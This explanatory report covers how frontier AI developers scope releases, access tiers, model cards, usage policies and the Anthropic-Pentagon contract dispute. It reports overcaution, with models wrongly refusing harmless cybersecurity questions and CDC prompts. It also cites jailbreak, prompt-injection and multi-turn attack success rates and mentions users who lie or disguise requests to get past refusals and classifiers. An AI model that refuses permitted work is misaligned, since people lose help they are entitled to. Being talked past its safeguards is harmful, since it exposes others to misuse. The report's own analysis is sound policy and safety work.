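# How AI developers decide who may use a frontier model, for what, and under which conditions

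## What a release decision settles and what feeds into it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse families all include such models. A release makes a model available to people outside the team that built it, in a stated form and on stated terms. The release decision settles who gets the model, what they may do with it, and which protections stay on while they use it. Developers have to decide much of this before they have the evidence, because people have not yet tried most of what they will eventually do with the model.

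Release decisions are difficult partly because frontier models are general-purpose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies that term to systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can therefore perform a variety of tasks. The maker of a program that reads chest X-rays can test it on that one task, but a frontier model has no such limit on its uses. The demonstrations that accompany Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) include a playable kitchen game, an insurance claim and a wedding seating chart, and Meta concedes there that it cannot anticipate during training every combination of goals, tools and constraints that users will bring.

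This breadth comes from training. Developers train one system on a huge body of text and code, and it learns many skills at once. The same skills that help a student work out why a cell culture died may also help someone who is trying to grow a pathogen, so it is hard to release a model that can help the first person but not the second.

### Why a yes or a no is too coarse

Biology shows why a simple yes or no on release is not enough. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes a test of 542 prompts that experts wrote and sorted into three tiers. The top tier covers a narrow set of catastrophic topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. The middle tier covers risky research topics that SecureBio would open to verified researchers, and the bottom tier covers ordinary biology, including some borderline topics, which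 it would open to everyone. Releasing a model without restrictions would give everyone access to the top tier, while withholding it would keep students and doctors from using it for ordinary biology.

Developers therefore make different decisions for different tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work (work that can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose), such as virology and toxicology. The change affected what users could do with a model that was already on the market.

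A model's deployment context matters as much as the task. This context is the users, tools, permissions, safeguards and surroundings with which the model actually runs. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as refusal training, monitoring or limits on access. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) found that Muse Spark wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions on its own, and 30.3% in the default mode of Meta AI, the company's chat assistant, which has further protections around the model. Whether Muse Spark will help with a network security question can therefore depend on the context in which it runs.

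### The forms a release can take

Meta's policy on severe risks, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, lists five forms of deployment. Meta does not grade them by whether it can reverse them, so the last column of the table is based on who holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

| Form | Who gets the model | Can the developer withdraw it? |
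|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Meta's own personnel | Yes |
| Limited deployment | A limited set of vetted outside parties, who get the final version | Yes, as long as the developer keeps the weights |
| Controlled deployment | A small percentage of product users, before broad availability | Yes |
| Closed release | The wide public, through Meta's products, without the weights | Yes |
| Open release | Anyone who downloads the weights | No |

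*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, warns that after an open release, developers will in effect be unable to decommission the systems that others build on the weights. The developer can publish a better version or stop supporting the old one, but existing copies remain. A closed release is also only partly reversible. Switching off a hosted model stops future use but does not recall the answers people already have. It also breaks products that customers have built on the model, so a developer who can withdraw it may still be slow to do so.

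The five forms cannot be ranked neatly by how cautious they are. A controlled deployment may give an unfinished version to unvetted members of the public, while a limited deployment gives the finished version to parties the company trusts. Organisations also use different terms. Partnership on AI uses "closed development" for a model that the public cannot access at all, whereas a "closed release" at Meta may reach everyone who uses its apps.

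Closed release also includes different kinds of access, such as a chat window or an application programming interface (API), through which outside developers connect their own software to a model. In October 2026 Meta offered Muse Wonder through its API and its coding product, and a companion model, Muse Wonder Full, only to subscribers of the coding product. Both count as closed because nobody outside Meta gets the weights, even though the two models are available to different groups of people.

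### How access became a matter of degree

The best-known early alternative to either releasing a model in full or withholding it was OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers), and OpenAI feared that people would use it for disinformation, impersonation and spam. In February it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Between releases, OpenAI and outside partners studied misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

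Staged release gave OpenAI more time, but each step was permanent because it was an open release. It also gave everyone access to the same model at the same time. OpenAI could not fully control the timetable either. In August 2019, two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replication of the largest version, which made withholding the original less effective.

*Structured Access* (2022), by the governance researcher Toby Shevlane, describes an arrangement in which the developer keeps the model on its own machines instead of distributing it. Outsiders can use the model, but the developer limits what they can do with it and how far they can modify or copy it. The developer can set different limits for different users and change them later. Most of the arrangements developers now use for their strongest models are based on this idea. The drawback falls mainly on outside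 researchers, who can examine only what the developer lets them, and only for as long as it allows.

### One decision from start to finish

Most large developers now publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they assess severe risks and what they must do before release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) opens with a similar definition, describing a set of protocols for severe risks from the most powerful capabilities of frontier models. Meta's framework, in its second version since April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Roughly, the framework applies to a model if it is likely to be more capable in one of those areas than earlier models, or if its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Meta uses other processes for harms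 that build up gradually or that people can partly repair.

Meta divides the work into three stages: anticipate; evaluate and mitigate; decide.

In the first stage, staff write down the model's likely capabilities, its intended uses and benefits, the computing power it will need, and which of the five forms of deployment they plan. An intended use is one the developer designed, tested or advertised the model for. Meta uses this description to pick a "reference class", a group of comparable models whose test results show what to expect and what to worry about. Experts also hold workshops to describe threat scenarios, which are chains of steps by which a model could contribute to a particular harm. In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find.

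Developers thus forecast a model's intended uses at the start, but that forecast does not and should not limit the later steps. Ziosi and colleagues stress that a developer must also consider foreseeable misuse, and they judge the methods for anticipating it to be immature.

The second stage begins with tests of the model before Meta adds safeguards, to find the upper bound of the danger. The planned deployment matters most here, because it determines which attackers Meta has to consider. For a closed release, testers consider an attacker who can reach the model only through an API and tries "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around its refusals. If Meta plans to publish the weights, they also consider an attacker who retrains the model. Meta did not plan to give anyone outside the company the weights of Muse Spark, so it left malicious retraining out of that assessment.

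Based on the results, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign one of three risk levels. "Moderate or lower" means that the model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario, and "high" means that deploying it could. A model is "critical" if continuing to develop it would itself be dangerous, or if it would make a threat scenario possible and no safeguard in the planned setting could prevent this. Meta rated Muse Spark "high" for chemical and biological risks because it could not rule out a substantial contribution. The company then added refusals on dangerous topics, ways to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over longer periods.

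With its protections in place, the deployed system scored 98.0% on the hazardous prompts in SecureBio's test, against 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. This is strong evidence that the protections work against people who simply ask, but weaker evidence that they work against people who persist. On a broader test of forbidden requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns got through to the model 44.6% of the time. The two results don't contradict each other, because the second test did not measure weapons questions in particular and ran on the model without the product's protections, but they show how much a verdict depends on the kind of attacker the testers had in mind.

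The decision in the third stage depends on residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Meta usually estimates it by reassessing the threat scenarios with the safeguards included. The research and product teams review the estimate, joined by reviewers from other disciplines if needed. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then requests more testing, requires further safeguards or approves the deployment. Elsewhere in the same framework, Meta makes the Chief AI Officer's approval a condition, so the director may have less freedom to decide than this description suggests.

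Both officers took part in the Muse Spark decision, and legal, policy, risk and compliance staff agreed on the scope of the deployment. The verdict was "moderate or lower", the level Meta requires for release. The officers who rate the danger before safeguards also judge how much remains afterwards. Meta's board oversees compliance and an internal governance team periodically reviews the process, but the framework gives no outside body a veto.

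According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves the release of models, while experts separately review the many applications built on them. Reviewers can therefore have new questions about an approved model with each product that uses it.

Meta matched its testing of Muse Spark to how each version would be released. The April assessment covered only the company's own app, and Meta put off a full assessment of whether highly skilled groups could use the model to develop novel biological weapons until a future deployment required it. Three months later, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covered a version that would also be offered to outside developers through an API, with the ability to call tools. Meta focused its tests on the API because it considered that the riskiest setting.

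In April, attackers who hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded in 11.7% of attempts on one benchmark. Meta treated this result as a baseline for the future because the app did not yet give the model the tools that most such attacks need. By July, the attacks had become a practical threat, and Meta reported a success rate of 0.7%. Meta could also no longer rule out "high" cybersecurity risk before safeguards were applied, and it added protections designed for the API. This was partly because of wider access, but the model had also improved, from 65.4% to 92.9% on a standard set of hacking exercises.

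### What the public gets to read

When a developer releases a model, it reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards in a system card. Google calls this a "model card", and Meta publishes "preparedness reports" for the same purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) is typical of recent cards for specialised models. It covers training data, tests of useful skills such as medicinal chemistry, tests for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, and safeguards, with a heading for "trust-based access". Many cards also state intended uses, but Ziosi and colleagues describe the adoption of such documents as uneven and say that most organisations do not systematically list possible misuses.

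A model card describes how a model behaves at launch. SecureBio now repeats its biology test at intervals. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' results barely changed, but one of Anthropic's models went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. Anyone relying on that model's card would have been wrong about what it would do.

### From scope to review

Developers use different names and committees, but they follow a common order of work in which each step needs the result of the one before. The developer first sets the scope, which defines the uses and users the release is for and those it forbids. It then draws up a risk profile, which describes what harms the model could cause, to whom, and how likely and severe they would be. The scope has to come first because likelihood depends on who will have the model and with what tools. To interpret the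 profile, the developer needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. It compares the profile with that standard for each group of users and each kind of task to set the terms of access, so the outcome is often a set of separate answers. Review comes last and leads the developer back to the scope. When Meta opened Muse Spark to outside developers, it changed the scope, and the profile it had drawn up in April no longer covered what it was about to release.

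## Intended, permitted, foreseeable and actual use

A developer who sets the scope of a release has to distinguish four kinds of use. Intended uses are those the developer designed, tested or advertised the model for. Permitted uses are those the developer's terms allow, whether or not anyone at the company had them in mind. Foreseeable uses are those the developer could reasonably expect from how people behave. Actual uses are what people do with the model once they have it.

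A developer may advertise a general chatbot for writing, research and code, while some of its users tell it about a divorce or a bereavement and want comfort more than information.

| Kind of use | What settles it | Emotional support from this chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The maker's design, tests and advertising | No, unless the maker starts to promote it |
| Permitted | The maker's terms | Yes, if the terms do not forbid it |
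| Foreseeable | What a reasonable developer would expect | Yes, because people confide in things that answer them |
| Actual | What users do | Yes, and only usage data can show how often |

A foreseeable use that falls outside the intended ones is called foreseeable misuse. Although "misuse" suggests wrongdoing, the term covers the bereaved user, who has done nothing wrong, as well as the spammer.

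Permission can also depend on who offers the conversation. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, a user may confide in ChatGPT. But nobody may offer other people a tool that gives tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A start-up could therefore break the rules by selling a very similar conversation as psychotherapy.

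In the definition of intended use, "tested" means that the developer checked whether the model does a job well enough to be offered for it. A developer may also test how its chatbot responds to users in distress because it expects to have some, but that does not make distress counselling an intended use.

### What a model card records

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. Its "intended use" section has three fields:

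- **Primary intended uses:** whether the developers had general or specific tasks in mind, such as recognising plants worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest.
- **Primary intended users:** for example, hobbyists or companies, which helps readers judge how well the model will cope with different kinds of input.
- **Out-of-scope uses:** technology that people might confuse with the model, and related settings where they might try it. One sample entry reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (tokens are words or pieces of words).

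Mitchell and colleagues took the idea for the model card's out-of-scope field from warning labels on food and toys. They illustrated the format with two models that each did one job, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. For models this narrow, even a short description of the intended use rules out many other uses. But the format lets developers define uses as broadly as they like, so a chatbot's developer can correctly enter "general assistance" as the intended use.

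The third field has also taken on new meanings. The sample entries from 2018 warn of settings where a model would work badly. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps the three fields but puts potential misuse under the out-of-scope heading. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes another entry, "scope", for known problems that the producer cannot or will not fix. Its example is a model without protections, whose producer does not want reports about prompt injections (instructions that an attacker inserts into the model's input).

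If a developer lists "emotional support" as out of scope for a chatbot, readers can't tell whether the developer thinks the chatbot is bad at it, forbids it, or doesn't want to hear complaints about it. A warning about quality might lead a company to test the chatbot further before building on it, but a prohibition should stop the company from using it for emotional support.

*Building Trust* also objects that the intended-use section covers who will use a model and for what, but not how. This is a serious gap for emotional support. A person might talk to a model once after a bad day or for several hours every night. The user and purpose are the same in both cases, but a developer might reasonably want to say different things about them.

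### Stated purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act makes two of these notions legal terms. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "intended purpose" as the use for which the provider intends an AI system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales materials, promotional statements and technical documentation all count as evidence of that intent. For example, a company that advertised its chatbot as a companion for lonely people would have trouble arguing later that it had intended it only as a writing aid.

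*Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act next defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that does not accord with the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If the company advertises only a writing aid, using it for emotional support falls under this definition, since leaving a use out of the brochure does not make it unforeseeable.

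The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) by the law firm White & Case criticises this definition for relying on an intended purpose without explaining whether the intention that counts is the provider's, the deployer's (the organisation that uses the system) or a third party's. The definition of intended purpose does name the provider, which partly answers the question. But it helps less when one company trains the model, a second builds a wellbeing app on it and a third gives the app to its staff, since each may have a different purpose.

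The maker's stated purpose matters even more in medical device law, where it decides whether the rules apply at all. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, but not if it is intended for general wellbeing. If two companies marketed the same chatbot, one as a treatment for depression and the other as a friendly listener, only the first would have to meet the requirements for devices. A general-purpose chatbot with no stated medical purpose doesn't have to meet them either, no matter how many people with depression use it.

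Rules that depend on stated purpose give companies a reason to state it narrowly. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses from their policies to limit their exposure under the AI Act. A lawyer quoted in the version carried by CEE Legal Matters called the provisions on changing a system's intended purpose a "massive time bomb". In the article's example, Microsoft forbids the use of its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but someone at another company screens CVs with it anyway. That company may have changed the system's intended purpose, and if so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, possibly without noticing.

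The rule would matter most once the Act's requirements for its listed high-risk uses apply. The EU has postponed these from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Even then, the rule would move legal duties from Microsoft to its customer without making the CV screening less likely.

### When OpenAI reviewed every application

In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API for GPT-3, its text generator. For about two years it required every application to pass a review before going live, a stricter control than a written statement. OpenAI said at the time that it wanted to be able to adjust access later because the downstream uses of its models were hard to predict. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI currently supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who its end users were, and what the developer planned to do about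 misuse.

How open-ended an application was mattered a great deal, because OpenAI considered apps that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt especially easy to misuse. Developers could improve their chances of approval by keeping a person in the loop, filtering the output, capping its length or restricting the topics. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, warned developers that they could find out whether an app was allowed only by going through the review. The book's sample app answered questions from a file of prepared answers, which put it in the category that OpenAI's guidelines called "almost-always approvable".

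By March 2021, more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) gives examples, including Viable, which summarised customer feedback, and Algolia, which used the model to search help pages and news archives. OpenAI had also approved Lucy, a conversational character who was the heroine of a virtual-reality story by Fable Studio.

Companion chatbots faced much tighter restrictions. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a reply said open-ended conversation was not allowed because "the risks are too high for people becoming attached", and because the chatbot could be misused or stray into medical or legal advice. In another thread, *Safety guidance*, a staff member called open-ended chatbots a disallowed use. A developer then quoted the guidelines, which were slightly less strict. They prohibited flirtatious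 and romantic bots but set a very high bar for general friendship bots.

Developers did not always find the reasons convincing. One complained in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* that OpenAI's rules had changed and no longer allowed an app that was already half built. The reply quoted OpenAI's list of risks, which included that a chatbot might distress people or encourage self-harm. The developer answered that a character in a game posed few of these risks, and suspected that OpenAI had banned romantic replies to avoid bad publicity.

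The best-known refusal involved Project December, a website run by the game designer Jason Rohrer. It hosted Samantha, a warm and talkative chatbot he had built with GPT-3, and let visitors create characters of their own. The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead* recounts how Joshua Barbeau used the site to imitate his fiancée, who had died eight years before, and found that talking to the imitation eased his grief. When Rohrer asked for a larger quota, OpenAI required him to stop users from making their own characters, filter sensitive topics and monitor conversations automatically. He refused the monitoring, according to NDTV, and OpenAI cut off his access in September 2021.

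In its email to Rohrer, OpenAI acknowledged that some users had found value in the site. So the company knew of an actual use that seemed to help people, had foreseen that type of use, and did not permit it. The fiancée's sister had raised a different worry, that people might have to grieve a second time if the AI became unavailable. Refusing a use after people have come to depend on it harms them in ways that refusing it beforehand does not.

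OpenAI dropped its pre-launch review of applications in stages. In November 2021 it removed the waiting list for the API but kept the review, and it promised to allow more uses as its safeguards improved (OpenAI, 2021). On 25 October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. From then on it relied on monitoring for violations. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, developers saw the change as a kind of self-assessment, in which they could launch sooner but might lose their investment if they had broken a rule.

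The company explained that it had approved the overwhelming majority of apps anyway and had become much better at monitoring. The approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks, since published guidelines had presumably discouraged many of the worst ideas before anyone submitted them. But a review that nearly every app passes is hard to justify to the developers waiting for it, especially when the platform has tens of thousands of them.

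On 30 November 2022, three weeks after the registration requirement ended, OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was an open-ended chatbot, the kind of product its staff had told outside developers they could not build.

### What people do with ChatGPT and Claude

The fullest public account of actual use is OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The team sampled about 1.1 million conversations from the free and paid consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, and took one message from each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the team grouped the categories into seven topics. No researcher read the messages. The team checked the method by comparing the model's labels with human ones on a public set of conversations.

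| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | about 29% | about 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |

The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. It also rose among people who had signed up early, so new users were not the main reason for the growth. A developer that had based its scope on a careful study of its first users would still have had to revise that scope.

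The conversations also went well beyond what OpenAI had once allowed in chatbots built by others. In the GPT-3 period, its guidelines limited those chatbots to a clear business or user purpose. In the ChatGPT sample, 11% of messages didn't ask for information or for a task to be done, but only expressed something, such as a greeting or a feeling.

Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role play. ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so if the year's average share held that month, roughly 50 million a day were about relationships or personal reflection.

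The true figure may be higher. The sample excluded users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, and deleted conversations. People may well be more likely to delete intimate conversations than others. Each message was also assigned to a single category, so a request for help with a letter to an estranged brother could count as writing. And because the figure is a share of messages, it doesn't measure how many people occasionally turn to ChatGPT for support.

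Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marc Zao-Sanders that put therapy and companionship much higher, ranking them as the most common use of generative AI. The study relied on Reddit posts, Quora answers and online articles, which they consider unrepresentative. They seem right, because people are more likely to post about a chatbot that consoled them than about one that fixed their grammar. OpenAI's data are far better for estimating shares, though OpenAI has an interest in the result and outsiders cannot inspect the conversations. The data also exclude companion apps that other companies have built on OpenAI's models.

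Anthropic has published similar research on Claude, also using automated classifiers to sort conversations by topic. Its early 2025 report, as Chatterji and colleagues summarise it, put programming at 33% of work-related conversations. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but that is a share of all messages, so a closer comparison is with technical help, which made up just over 10% of work-related ChatGPT messages in July 2025. The gap is still large, and Chatterji and colleagues attribute it partly to differences between the two products' users. Because usage can differ this much even between two general-purpose chatbots, a developer cannot safely use a competitor's figures to predict its own.

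### Can a general-purpose model be scoped in advance?

These findings bear on a common argument that intended-use statements are pointless for frontier models. It goes like this:

1. People can put a general-purpose model to more uses than anyone could list.
2. Before release, the developer cannot foresee which of these uses people will take up.
3. A scope has to list the uses it covers.
4. So any scope written in advance will either leave out important uses or be so broad that it rules out nothing.

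Three topics accounted for about 77% of ChatGPT conversations, so a developer can describe most use in a page. This matters less than it seems, because the common uses are not necessarily the risky ones. A category like "health, fitness, beauty or self-care" can include both a request for a running plan and a question about stopping medication.

OpenAI's experience counts both for and against premise 2. The use of ChatGPT for emotional support could not have surprised the company, which had written about the danger of emotional attachment well before ChatGPT existed. One of its employees had also published an essay in The Pudding (2021) about telling GPT-3, instead of friends, about feelings for someone that were still unresolved after two years.

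*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation and malware, and then found people using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated such misuse or not expected so much of it. It had also capped the length of outputs to prevent long misleading articles, until a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations. Developers can often name the kinds of use in advance, but they are much worse at guessing how common each will be.

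Premise 3 is the weakest, because a scope can be defined without a complete list of uses. It can work by exclusion, as the usage policies of most chatbots do, so that everything unlisted is allowed. It can also work by condition, for example by allowing health questions but not an automated medical decision that no person reviews. The drawback of exclusion is that a harmful use nobody thought of is permitted until someone notices it.

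The conclusion therefore holds only for scopes that try to list every use of a model. It also assumes that limits should be set for the model, but a developer can instead set them for a product, a set of tools or a group of users. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) proposes "prompt cards", each of which describes a single application of a language model. The example card, for a chat program about footballers, gives education as the main use and puts professional scouting out of scope because the program's data are old and its functions are too limited. Questions unrelated to the data are also out of scope. These limits are more definite than any that could be written for the underlying model.

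OpenAI has returned to this approach in places. When it opened its store for custom versions of ChatGPT in January 2024, it banned those aimed at romantic companionship (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). It has also brought back app-by-app review for apps that run inside ChatGPT, which developers have been able to submit since December 2025 (Bloomberg, 2025, *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT*). These apps must suit all audiences, and they may request only the information they need to work (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*). OpenAI can remove an approved app that later breaks the rules (OpenAI, *App submission guidelines*). It also grants a few partners exceptions to its usage policies, each covering one approved use under set conditions.

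One weakness of scoping by product is that it covers only the products that somebody checks. The Center for American Progress has criticised AI developers for adding safety measures to their own products while asking almost nothing of outside companies that use the same models through an API. OpenAI's current policy requires prior approval for services that resell direct access to its models, but this requirement does not cover ordinary applications built on a model.

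The other is that users can ignore a product's purpose just as they ignore a model's. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* describes how Luke Whiting and a friend built a chatbot to entertain people. It received thousands of messages, many from people who were suffering. Some were close to homelessness, others wrote about harming themselves, and a small group talked to the bot incessantly. The founders shut it down. Although their product was small and its intended use was clear, they learned how people actually used it only by looking at the messages.

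A prompt card suits the football program because the program can refuse questions about anything else. ChatGPT is also a product, but it is about as general as its underlying model. If OpenAI made it refuse every sad message, it would become useless for much of what people want from it. The risk assessment for a chatbot like that has to include emotional support, even if the developer never intended that use.

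## Prohibited uses and who may be exempted

Developers forbid some uses of their models in a usage policy, which customers accept as part of their contract. The policy contains three kinds of rule. Some bans apply to everyone. Some uses are open to anyone who takes on extra duties, such as having a qualified person check the output. The developer will lift other bans for customers it approves.

### How the policies are built

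Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three parts. The "Universal Usage Standards" ban malware, weapons design and election disinformation, among other things. The "High-risk Use Case Requirements" set duties for uses that can affect a person's health, rights or livelihood. The third part gives guidelines for particular products, including a duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI. OpenAI groups its rules by aim, under headings such as "Protect people" and "Respect privacy", and mixes bans with duties. It then describes the exceptions it may grant.

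Google, Meta and xAI have published shorter policies. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, revised in December 2024, has four groups of bans. Google reserves the right to make exceptions for education, science or art, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Meta attaches a list of bans to the licence for Llama, its family of models with public weights. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, mostly tells users in its January 2025 policy to obey the law, avoid harming people or property, and respect the model's guardrails.

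| Kind of rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ban for everyone | Sexual content involving children | All sexually explicit content |
| Use allowed with added duties | Automating high-stakes decisions on housing, credit or jobs, if a person reviews them | Recommendations on the same matters, if a qualified person reviews them and those affected know that AI was involved |
| Ban the company may lift | National security and law enforcement work, after OpenAI's approval | Some restrictions on government customers, by special contract |

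Readers can't always tell which bans are absolute. Anthropic calls its bans universal, but it may agree to different restrictions with a government customer if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. It doesn't list the bans it would never lift. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US government, gives an example of such an agreement. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

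### The same advice under two policies

Suppose a start-up builds an app that reads a tenant's lease and tells the tenant whether to withhold rent. OpenAI's rule on licensed advice would require the "appropriate involvement" of a professional, but it does not define that phrase, so it might be enough for a lawyer to design the app's questions and check a sample of its answers. Anthropic would require a qualified person to review each recommendation, with the authority to change it, before the tenant sees it. It would also require that the tenant be told that AI produced the advice. An app that answers instantly could therefore comply with OpenAI's rule but break Anthropic's.

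Anthropic exempts general information, such as an explanation of what tenancy law says. It also waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned. For example, where the law permits, an insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full without review, but a person must review a partial payment. Reviewers can then spend their time on decisions where a mistake would hurt the customer.

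Both companies have changed whom these rules cover. In 2025 OpenAI banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license". Some lawyers took this to mean ChatGPT would stop giving legal advice, but it still drafted contracts on request, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). OpenAI's 2026 wording covers only people who build or offer tools for others. Anthropic once limited its high-risk duties to outputs that consumers would see, and exempted dealings between businesses. Its current rules have no such limit and cover an employer that uses Claude privately to rank job applicants.

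The three shorter policies rely more on the law. Google prohibits misleading claims of expertise in fields such as health and law, and Meta's Llama terms prohibit the unlicensed practice of a profession. xAI tells users in regulated industries to follow the regulations.

### Contracts, refusals and blocks

ChatGPT could keep drafting contracts because a rule in a policy does not change what a model does. A developer that wants to prevent a use can also train the model to refuse it, or run a separate system that blocks it. These measures work differently when a user lies, for example by asking for help breaking into a company's network and falsely claiming that the company has hired them to test its security.

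Anthropic's policy allows security testing if the system's owner has authorised it. A user who falsely claims to have that authorisation and attacks the system is in breach of contract. The breach gives Anthropic grounds to suspend the account if it finds out, but the contract does not stop the attack.

A model trained to refuse such requests receives little information beyond the conversation and usually cannot check what the user says. It may therefore help a user who lies convincingly and refuse an honest tester who explains the job badly. Honest institutions can be refused too. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to set up access suited to its work.

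A separate classifier can block a whole category of requests, whatever reason the user gives. Lying about the purpose then achieves little, and the user has to disguise the request itself to get past the classifier. Because the classifier also blocks honest testers, Anthropic adjusts these safeguards for security researchers it has verified. Anthropic tells users that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy.

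A developer's contractual ban may also not apply when another company sells access to the model. OpenAI's terms prohibited military use in 2023, but TechRadar reported that several OpenAI employees said the Pentagon had used the company's models. The Pentagon got access through Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology and sold it under different terms. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in 2024.

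### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's restrictions on the US military depended almost entirely on a contract. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, used a version of Claude called Claude Gov. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, and the monitoring in Claude Gov could not block anything. The California court called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit".

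This arrangement caused no trouble for most of two years. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

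Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the ban on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given the harm a mistake could cause. He defended the ban on surveillance by arguing that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not been written to address. The Department of War wanted to decide for itself which uses to allow. In January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

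Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security, not a danger to it. On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

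At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later described a much narrower measure, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

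Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company to express doubts about working with it.

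### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department on 27 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that OpenAI rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allows the Department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had rejected.

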